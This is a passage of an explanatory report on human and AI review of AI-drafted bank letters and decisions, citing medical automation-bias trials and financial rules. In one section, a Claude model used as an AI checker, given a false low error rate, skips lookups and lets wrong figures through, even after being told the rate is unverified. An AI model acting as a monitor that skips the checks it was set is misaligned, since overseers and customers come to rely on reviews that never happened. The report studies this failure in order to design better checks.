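O´Kane and colleagues also cite a much better result for human review, in which it reduced the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, who examined 217 notes that doctors had dictated in 2016. Software turned the recordings into text, and people then corrected them in two stages:

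| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 138 | 63.6% |
| After a professional transcriptionist edited it | 32 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor reviewed and signed it | 17 | 7.8% |

The number of notes with a significant error fell by 121, and 106 of that drop came before the doctors' review. The transcriptionists' only task was to make the text match the recording. The doctors' review still roughly halved the number of notes that had a significant error.

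The task was also easier than checking Maria's letter. The software was supposed to write down what the doctor had said, so any doubtful passage could be checked against the recording. Many errors made no sense, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" for "serial". An AI that composes a letter can write a false sentence that makes sense, and there is no recording to compare it with. The doctor in Zhou's study was also checking her own words and might remember them, whereas the reviewer at a bank may never have seen the file before.

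Even careful checkers miss errors. When two researchers independently marked the errors in a sample of these notes, each missed about a fifth of those the other marked.

The study gives a bank more reason to split the review between two people than to trust a signature. One could compare every claim in the letter with the file, and the other could then judge whether the letter treats the customer fairly. This costs more, so it makes sense for letters where a mistake would do serious harm.

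### When is a full check worth the time?

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a simple way to compare the time spent checking a draft with the time spent dealing with mistakes. In its example, a business brief contains nine figures that each take three minutes to look up, so a full check takes 27 minutes. If a wrong figure reaches the client, someone needs ten hours to deal with the consequences.

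Let *q* be the share of drafts that contain an error. Without a check, mistakes cost an average of *q* × 600 minutes per draft. A check that finds every error is worth its 27 minutes if:

*q* × 600 > 27

*q* > 27 / 600 = 4.5%

If more than 4.5% of the drafts are wrong, the full check saves time. Lijo chose the figures behind this threshold for his experiment and did not measure them, so a bank has to use its own. Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes to verify Maria's letter, and a wrong letter leads to five hours of complaints and corrections. The break-even error rate is then 6 / 300, or 2%. The five hours should include the harm to Maria as well as the bank's own work, or the calculation will favour sending her mistakes that she has to sort out herself.

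The formula assumes that the check finds every error. If it finds only a share *s* of them, the break-even rate becomes 27 / (600 × *s*). For a reviewer who finds one error in three, like the doctors in Biro's study, the rate rises from 4.5% to 13.5%. The bank should find out why such reviewers miss so many errors before deciding to stop the checks.

#### A better drafter may not produce better letters

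Real reviewers can also choose how long to look. In Lijo's model, *κ* is the average number of minutes a reviewer takes to find an error that is there. After *V* minutes, the chance that the reviewer has still not found it is e^(−*V*/*κ*). Finding it saves *c* − *R*, where *c* is the loss from an escaped error and *R* is the time needed to repair the draft.

A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking would save only one minute:

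*q* × e^(−*V*/*κ*) × (*c* − *R*) / *κ* = 1

The first two terms multiplied together are the share of drafts that go out with an error. Rearranging gives:

share that goes out wrong = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

The share of drafts that go out wrong does not depend on the drafter's error rate, *q*. With Lijo's example values of *κ* = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10, the share is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of the drafts are wrong, the reviewer checks each for about 12 minutes. If a better AI reduces the error rate to 2%, she checks each for about four minutes, so the bank gets its letters faster, but 0.85% still go out wrong. Accuracy improves only when the drafter's error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

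The share does depend on *κ*. If the bank halves the time it takes to find an error, for example by linking each claim to its source, the share falls to about 0.42%. This is a strong argument for making drafts easy to check as well as accurate. But Lijo has not tested the theory on people, and it assumes that reviewers know the true error rate and weigh their time rationally.

#### AI reviewers that trusted a false record

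Lijo tested one part of the theory on AI reviewers. Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one line at a time, and its instructions set a penalty of three minutes for each lookup and ten hours for each error it missed.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it mostly based its checking on that rate. It looked up nothing in three out of four reviews when the rate was 2%, and checked every line when the rate was 10% or higher.

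He then gave the reviewer 40 briefs from a set in which 30% were wrong, but told it the rate was 3%. It looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine briefs (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, none did. With the time values assigned in the experiment, understating the rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes per brief in mistakes.

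A warning didn't solve the problem. In another 40 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever a reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the brief, so the reviewers failed because they did not look.

This small, single-author study tested one model, which was following prices in its instructions, so it is weak evidence of how a bank's staff would behave. It is relevant to a bank that wants a second AI to check the first, and such a bank should require the lookups instead of letting the checker decide whether they are worthwhile.

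The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. By the rule of three, about 67 error-free drafts would be enough to show with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 4.5%. A bank could use the same test to relax its checks on routine letters. But copying figures is easier than explaining a refusal, so the bank would need an error-free sample of each kind of letter.

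### Approval before use and supervision afterwards

Financial firms already have rules about which communications someone must approve in advance. In the United States, FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, divides written communications with ordinary investors by audience size.

Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a "retail communication" is one that reaches more than 25 retail investors within any 30-day period. A registered principal, a qualified supervisor at the firm, must generally approve it before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. Messages to 25 or fewer retail investors within that period are "correspondence". According to *FINRA Rule 2210 Explained*, a guide by the consultancy InnReg, firms must supervise and review correspondence, but a principal does not always have to approve it beforehand.

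The division makes sense when people write the messages. A mistake in a mass mailing reaches thousands of customers, while approving every individual email would take too long. AI makes the division harder to apply because it can write 500 slightly different letters from one instruction. Each letter has one recipient, but an error in the instruction could appear in all 500. A cautious broker would have a principal approve the instruction and the standard wording before use, and then review individual letters.

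Audience size is also a poor guide to when a refusal letter should be reviewed. Maria's bank would do better to decide by how much harm a mistake could do, because a wrong letter to one rejected applicant may do more damage than a clumsy newsletter to thousands. FINRA's rule doesn't cover the bank's account refusals, but by its logic Maria's letter would look like correspondence that a supervisor could review after it is sent, because it has only one reader.

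#### Financial promotions in the UK

Section 21 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars a business from inviting or inducing people to engage in investment activity unless it is an authorised firm, an authorised firm has approved the content, or an exemption applies. Since February 2024, an authorised firm has generally needed specific permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, to approve promotions for unauthorised businesses.

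The approving firm must confirm that the promotion complies with the FCA's rules and withdraw its approval if the promotion stops complying. An authorised firm can issue its own promotions without outside approval, but it is responsible for making them fair, clear and not misleading.

The FCA's rules also prevent a firm from approving a promotion made in a telephone call or other interactive dialogue. The approver can't confirm the wording of a conversation that hasn't happened. An AI chatbot raises the same problem when it composes new sentences for each customer. A firm that approves the chatbot's instructions, or a sample of its answers, has not approved what the chatbot will tell the next customer.

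If the AI ends Maria's refusal letter by inviting her to try one of the bank's investment products, the promotion rules may apply to that sentence, even though a refusal letter is not normally a promotion. The reviewer should delete the invitation unless the bank has cleared the wording.

### A release step for a refusal letter

A bank can use these findings to design the final step before Maria's letter goes out. No study in this field has tested the whole design, so a bank should treat it as a starting point and measure how many errors still get through.

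The AI should start drafting only after the analyst has signed the refusal and recorded her reasons, so that the draft can't influence her decision. It also shouldn't write the whole letter, since somebody has to check every sentence it writes.

| Part of the letter | Who supplies the wording | What stops the letter from going out |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | Software copies it from the analyst's signed decision | The letter and the decision differ |
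| The reasons | AI drafts them from the analyst's recorded reasons | A claim has no source, or the source does not support it |
| What Maria can do next | AI drafts it from the bank's current policy | The policy contains no such rule or option |
| How to complain or ask for a review | The legal team, in locked text | The text is missing, altered or out of date |
| Contact details | Software inserts them | A name or address does not match the file |

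**Every claim should link to its source.** The system should show the source document beside each sentence, opened at the relevant passage. When the reviewer clicks on "did not receive a reply", she should see the bank's correspondence with Maria, including the reply of 14 March. The link only helps if she reads the document. For a negative claim like this one, the system has to show the results of a search through all Maria's messages, because a single document isn't enough.

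**The reviewer should check the draft against a separate list of required content.** The legal and customer service teams should write the list before the AI is in use. For a refusal, it might include the main reason, the complaint procedure, and any right to have a person review an automated decision. With the list, the reviewer notices the missing complaint procedure without having to remember that the letter needs one. A fixed list can't cover everything, so the reviewer should also ask what Maria would need to know that the letter leaves out.

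**The bank should list what the letter must not contain.** If the bank has sent the authorities a suspicious activity report about Maria, the letter must not reveal it. An ordinary reviewer may not know the report exists, and so might be unable to check for hints of it. The system should send such letters to the compliance officer's team without showing other staff why.

Software can insert the approved legal paragraph after the AI has finished and confirm that it matches the approved version character by character. This is more reliable than telling the AI to copy the paragraph exactly. The legal team still has to keep the text up to date, or the bank will send the same outdated paragraph to everyone.

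**The send button should stay disabled until the reviewer has resolved every exception.** In Maria's case, the system would show three: a claim that the file contradicts, a waiting period with no source, and a missing complaint procedure. The reviewer would correct the claim, delete the waiting period and add the procedure. For each exception, she should have to fix the text or give a reason for leaving it unchanged, because letting her dismiss them all with one click on "ignore" would return the bank to nominal sign-off. Somebody else should approve any letter that goes out without its required wording.

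Automatic checks can find some of these exceptions, but probably not all. The best checker in the study by Chen and colleagues found 59 of the 102 specific errors that a physician had identified, and flagged another 75 that the physician had not. At that rate, more than half of its warnings would be false, and reviewers would soon learn to dismiss them. The bank should therefore let software block a letter only for problems it can detect reliably, such as a missing paragraph, and show less certain warnings to the reviewer as questions.

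A reviewer's approval should apply only to the exact version she has read. If a colleague changes the reason for refusal after she approves the letter, the system should cancel her approval and run the checks again. If nobody reviews a letter in time, the system should pass it to another reviewer and should never send it to the customer unreviewed.

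## How often do reviewers catch the AI's errors?

Maria's analyst sees the AI's advice to refuse before she decides. Researchers study the effect of such advice by planting errors in it and counting the wrong decisions that follow. Most of these experiments involve doctors, whose cases often have a known right answer.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six invented cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which taught them to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six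 cases.

Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they cover all six cases and only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the doctors scored about 23 points lower on the faulty cases, twice the overall difference of 11.6. Some doctors also never saw the errors, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

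The trial does not show whether the AI course helped. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, that every doctor had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with.

### Is flawed advice worse than none?

The trial compared doctors who received flawed AI advice with doctors who received error-free AI advice. It had no group working without AI advice, so it does not show that doctors would do better without AI.

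*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial by the same team, which included a group without AI. Doctors who could consult an AI model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Doctors who received flawed advice in the first trial scored 73.3%, far above the doctors without AI in the second. But doctors were not randomly assigned between the two trials, and the cases may have differed in difficulty, so this is only a hint that flawed help can still be better than none.

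Whether it is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *a* be a reviewer's accuracy when the AI is right, *b* her accuracy when it is wrong, and *u* her accuracy without it. If a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong, the AI improves her average accuracy when:

(1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *b* > *u*

*e* < (*a* − *u*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose an analyst gets 90% of cases right when the AI is right, 40% when it is wrong, and 80% when she works without it. The AI improves her accuracy as long as fewer than 20% of its recommendations are wrong. If it is wrong 5% of the time, her accuracy rises to 87.5%, even though she follows most of its errors.

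A bank needs all three figures for this calculation, but many experiments measure only *a* and *b*. The formula also counts every mistake equally. If the AI's errors fall mainly on customers with foreign names, the average can improve while decisions about those customers get worse.

### Does experience protect reviewers?

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each one looked. Every mammogram came with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

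| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference, but the best group still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

The suggestions came from the researchers, who told the readers that an AI had produced them. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real screening system's would be, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but we can't use it to estimate how often this happens in a working clinic. Real reviewers might do even worse, since they rarely see an error.

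A missing AI warning can also mislead a reviewer. In a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez also covers, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% on their own and 39% with the AI. Because the same readers worked both ways, the study shows that they did worse with AI help on those cases. But it was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. An analyst could similarly miss a problem in a KYC file where the AI flagged nothing.

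AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a similar result from Jabbour and colleagues. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy from its baseline to 61.7%. When the AI also explained its predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

Part of the problem may have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. A bank's analysts might therefore be just as ready to accept a mistake in a senior colleague's summary as in the AI's.

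Experienced reviewers may also lose skill once they start using AI. Before AI came into routine use at four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. In the three months afterwards, their rate without AI was 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. But if the skill loss is real, *u* in the formula falls as reviewers use the AI, and a bank would have to measure it more than once.

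### When the person makes the result worse

The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies. Wilson and colleagues report its main finding that people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. They did worse on tasks that required a decision, but better on tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to do worse when the AI alone outperformed the people alone, and better when it did not.

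Simple arithmetic helps explain this pattern. Suppose each case has two possible outcomes, so an override corrects a wrong recommendation or spoils a right one. The AI is right in a share *A* of cases. The reviewer overrides a share *h* of its wrong recommendations and a share *k* of its right ones. She improves the results only if she corrects more cases than she spoils:

*h* × (1 − *A*) > *k* × *A*

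*h* / *k* > *A* / (1 − *A*)

If the AI is right 60% of the time, a reviewer improves on its accuracy only if she is more than 1.5 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely. For example, suppose the AI judges 95 of 100 alerts correctly. A reviewer who corrects two of the five errors but overturns three correct recommendations ends up with 94 right, one fewer than the AI alone.

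The reviewer may still be worth having if the mistakes she corrects would cost more than the ones she adds.

The meta-analysis doesn't establish that better models lead to poorer outcomes, though Wilson and colleagues infer from it that they may. It compares people using AI with the better of the person or the AI alone, and that benchmark rises as the AI improves. In the Pakistani trial that had a no-AI group, doctors using the AI scored 11.5 points lower than the AI alone but much higher than doctors without it. The gap between doctors with and without AI was smaller in a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Fifty doctors had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

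The law determines which comparison matters to a bank. If software may lawfully close an alert, the bank should check whether a reviewer improves on the AI alone. EU AML law requires a person to be involved in accepting or refusing Maria, so the useful comparison there is between the analyst's decisions with the AI and without it.

Some combinations of human and AI work well. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests this is because the AI marks a specific place that the radiologist can inspect quickly. Checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is plausible for banks too. An analyst can check a name match by comparing two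 birth dates, but checking a claim that Maria's payments look like laundering could require a full investigation.

### Bankers with a biased AI

None of these experiments tested people who review AML alerts or KYC files. The closest is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), in which the European Commission's research centre studied lending and hiring decisions. Its participants were 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources.

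In the banking half, members of the public first played the borrowers. Each received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, tripled it through an investment, and chose how much to repay. The bankers then saw 12 pairs of borrowers and chose one from each pair to lend to. They knew each borrower's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had repaid.

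Some bankers decided alone. Others had advice from a "generic" AI, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, or from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two AIs equally often, so their review did not stop the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to follow their own preferences. Germans and Italians each preferred applicants of their own nationality.

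Unlike the radiologists, who deferred to the AI, these participants followed its advice in only 55% of cases, when a coin toss would have matched it in about half. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission group that ran the project, wrote that participants "largely ignored" the AI. A bank can therefore have reviewers who don't defer to the AI and still get unfair decisions. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, which suggests that instructions and incentives matter as much as attention.

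The study used small stakes and invented loans, and it measured discrimination instead of factual errors. It also illustrates why there is less evidence outside medicine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that showing an AI biased a decision requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, people disagree about what a fair outcome is. In AML, a bank may never learn whether a customer whose alert it closed was laundering money.

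For these reasons, a bank shouldn't use the radiologists' 45.5% to estimate how often its own analysts catch the AI's errors. But the results do make it reasonable to expect that wrong advice and missing warnings will both lead to worse decisions, and that neither experience nor a course on AI will remove the problem.

### A field trial that found no shift

A much larger trial found no sign that doctors copied an AI's conclusions. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Two thirds, chosen at random, talked to an intake chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

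The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report and then saw the patient. Consultations took 3.14 minutes on average when the patient had used the chatbot alone, compared with 4.41 minutes without it.

Tao and colleagues looked for automation bias by training software to tell from a doctor's notes whether the patient had used the chatbot. It did little better than chance on a sample of 876 notes. The doctors also recorded similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments with and without the reports. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the AI's content.

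The trial is weak evidence of how often reviewers catch errors, because the researchers did not plant any. Where the specialists had written notes, the notes openly disagreed with the chatbot's report in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. If the reports were mostly right, a doctor who relied on them heavily would write much the same notes as one who ignored them. The trial therefore can't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong report.

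The set-up may also have protected the doctors. The report appeared on the patient's phone, so they could not copy it into their notes, and they then questioned the patient themselves. An analyst who reads only the AI's summary has no second source unless she opens the documents or calls Maria.

### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, is about public agencies, but the argument also applies to regulated firms. In Wilson and colleagues' summary, Green starts by observing that such rules are based on the assumption, made without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the rule protects nobody and makes a flawed system look acceptable. Agencies then adopt systems they would otherwise have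 had to reject, and use the human overseer to avoid accountability for the harm those systems cause.

Wilson and colleagues call the commercial version "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which a firm exaggerates its care for the environment. They trace part of the problem to the word "loop". In a robotics control loop, sensors send information to an operator, whose instructions go back to the machine. In ordinary speech, being "in the loop" only means being kept informed. A firm can use the phrase in this weaker sense and let customers assume the stronger one.

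The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, excluded systems in which a person played a role. Wilson and colleagues argue that this exclusion gave firms a reason to claim a human role without describing it. They propose asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports the answer. If a firm has no evidence that the person affects decisions, it is probably humanwashing.

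The experiments support much of Green's argument. A bank that buys a poor screening tool because "an analyst checks everything" is relying on the analyst to catch the tool's errors, which trained doctors and experienced radiologists often failed to do.

### The case for keeping a reviewer

The same experiments show that reviewers catch some errors. The very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and the child-protection staff in Allegheny County often resisted faulty scores. If the AI in the invented bank is wrong about 60 of the 3,000 alerts it passes on in a month, reviewers who corrected 45% of those errors would fix 27 cases. That would matter to the 27 customers, provided the reviewers changed fewer than 27 correct recommendations to wrong ones, but it wouldn't justify buying a worse AI.

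A reviewer can also make exceptions. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet and society research, studied credit lending and concluded that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. For example, if Maria's supplier has closed and can't confirm her invoices, an analyst can accept her bank statements instead. Average accuracy is a poor measure of the value of such exceptions, because unusual cases are rare and the right answer may be a matter of judgment.

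Naming a decision-maker also provides accountability, because Maria then has someone who must explain the refusal and can reverse it. Courts and regulators may start to ask for such explanations. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article in which Daniel Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to be able to give a reason for following or rejecting an AI's advice, other than that the AI gave it.

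But accountability is fair only if the person could have found the error. If an analyst has four seconds per file and no access to the sanctions entry, blaming her for a wrong refusal protects the managers who designed her job. Green's objection is strongest here. It is a good reason not to count a reviewer as a safeguard until the bank has tested her, and to hold the managers responsible for that test. But it doesn't justify removing her, because the flawed AI would then decide alone.

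### Institutional checks

Some errors are invisible to any single reviewer. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that doctors and nurses saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the model's overall performance.

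EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore proposes moving from individual oversight to an integrated system. The organisation would test and update the AI for fairness, train its staff, and tell them when to override a recommendation. It would also continuously monitor the results of AI-assisted decisions and show decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

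Before buying a tool, a bank could test it on old cases whose outcomes it knows with some confidence. Analysts would decide some cases with the tool and others without it, which would give the bank its own values for *a*, *b* and *u*. If the analysts did no better with the tool, the bank would have to justify buying it on other grounds, such as speed.

Institutional checks could replace case-by-case approval for some steps, such as closing low-risk alerts, where the law permits automation and reviewers add little. They can't replace it when the bank accepts or refuses a customer under Article 76(5), and they would miss an individual mistake such as Maria's false sanctions match.

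## How can a review be designed so that the person judges independently?

If Maria's analyst sees the AI's advice before deciding, neither the analyst nor the bank can tell what she would have decided without it. The bank can prevent this because it controls what the screen shows and in what order.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula that shows what an independent check is worth. The article is about AI that writes software and AI that checks it, but the formula fits any maker and checker. Let *b* be the chance that the AI gets a particular case wrong, and *t* the chance that the reviewer overlooks the error. Both vary from case to case. The share of cases in which an error gets through is:

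average of (*b* × *t*) = (average *b*) × (average *t*) + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when the AI and the reviewer tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose half of all files are easy and half are hard. The AI is wrong on 2% of the easy files and 18% of the hard ones. The reviewer overlooks 10% of the errors in easy files and 50% in hard ones. Multiplying the average rates (10% for the AI and 30% for the reviewer) gives an estimate that 3% of files will go out wrong. The true figure is 4.6%, because most of the AI's errors are in the hard files, where the reviewer overlooks more of them.

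The reviewer and the AI will inevitably make some of the same errors, since some files are hard for everyone. Ghanem argues that reading the AI's conclusion first leads to more shared errors, because the reviewer's judgment then depends on the AI's. The article does not test this hypothesis, but other researchers have tested several ways to keep the two judgments independent.

### Recording a judgment first

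The most direct remedy is for the analyst to record her own decision before the system shows her the AI's advice. If the two differ, she has a specific reason to look at the file again. Researchers call this approach a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes the person think.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 online participants, who saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they either answered before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often participants chose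 the right ingredient to remove.

| Design | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, though people without AI still did much better. Overall scores were almost the same whether or not the AI was presented with a forcing design, which implies that participants with forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% correct, compared with 72%). A bank therefore gains most from these designs where following a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a right one.

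The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other. The 30-second wait is the easiest to build and would take only 25 hours a month for the invented bank's 3,000 alerts. But a reviewer can spend the wait reading her email, whereas recording a judgment requires her to at least choose one.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on the AI, so a bank shouldn't choose a screen by asking staff which one they like. The benefit also depended on personality. On questions the AI got wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thinking. Among the others, the increase from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

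Later results are mixed. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI and found it less helpful. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373) in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

A reviewer can also judge first and then defer to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw the AI's assessment and could then revise their ratings. Their reasons for changing a rating were split fairly evenly between the AI pointing out a finding they had missed, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence in a rating, the main reason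 was trust in the AI. A bank should therefore ask an analyst who changes her decision after seeing the AI's output which fact in the file led her to change it.

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice may also benefit less from that advice when it is right. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. A bank that tries this design should measure how its analysts respond to correct advice as well as wrong advice.

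### Showing evidence before conclusions

Forensic examiners have a similar problem when they know what the police suspect before they examine the evidence. One remedy is sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the evidence before seeing information that could bias her. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) proposes a version for mental health assessments in legal cases. It argues that self-awareness is not enough to prevent bias, and that experts are wrong to believe that bias affects only unethical or incompetent colleagues. If that is right, a banner telling analysts to "beware of automation bias" will do little to prevent it.

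In Maria's case, the analyst would first compare her passport with the sanctions entry, then see the match score, and finally the recommendation. This works only if the evidence wasn't selected just to support the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises existing forcing designs because they withhold the machine's decision but explain only that decision. An analyst who sees five red flags and no verdict can easily guess the verdict. The first screens should therefore show the original documents, including those in Maria's favour.

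The same principle applies to approvals within a longer process. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out social science studies from the research question to the finished paper. In one version, people had to approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the publication. They gave each approval before they could see the later results, so nobody could approve a method because it had produced an exciting answer. Reviewers found critical failures in 16 of 100 runs with these approvals and in 72 of 100 runs without them.

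The approvals alone don't explain the better results, because the version with approvals also used fixed code to prepare the data and calculate the results, while the other version let the AI write its own. A further 80 runs suggest that both changes helped. The researchers did not measure how the approvers behaved, such as how long they spent on each decision.

A bank can apply this by deciding which documents would prove the source of Maria's funds before it sees what she sends. It can also have the analyst decide whether the name match is correct before the system calculates a risk score. Otherwise a false match may raise the score, and the high score may then make the match look more convincing.

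### What should the AI's explanation look like?

The format of the AI's advice still matters after the analyst has made her own judgment. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 patient cases each, and randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
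|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

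Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find the AI's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis. The AI was also more accurate when it reasoned in steps, which may explain part of the gain. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for the AI's correctness, but the advantage was no longer significant when they included only cases in which the formats were all right or all wrong.

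Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors shown a ranked list of five options stop considering a sixth because the list looks complete. A bank's screen could have the same effect if it listed five possible reasons for Maria's missing invoices but left out the possibility that her supplier had closed.

Explanations help most when they are quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if verifying the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Leaving out part of the explanation to make people think seems to help less than showing all of it. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, where 264 people looked for the shortest paths through networks and another 210 corrected short texts, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked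 better. A bank can therefore hold back the AI's reasoning until the analyst has judged the file, then show all of it with links to the sources.

### Asking for reasons when people agree

If the bank requires a short reason whether an analyst agrees with the AI or overrides it, agreeing is no longer the easier choice. Having to give a reason may also help her notice when she can't justify agreeing.

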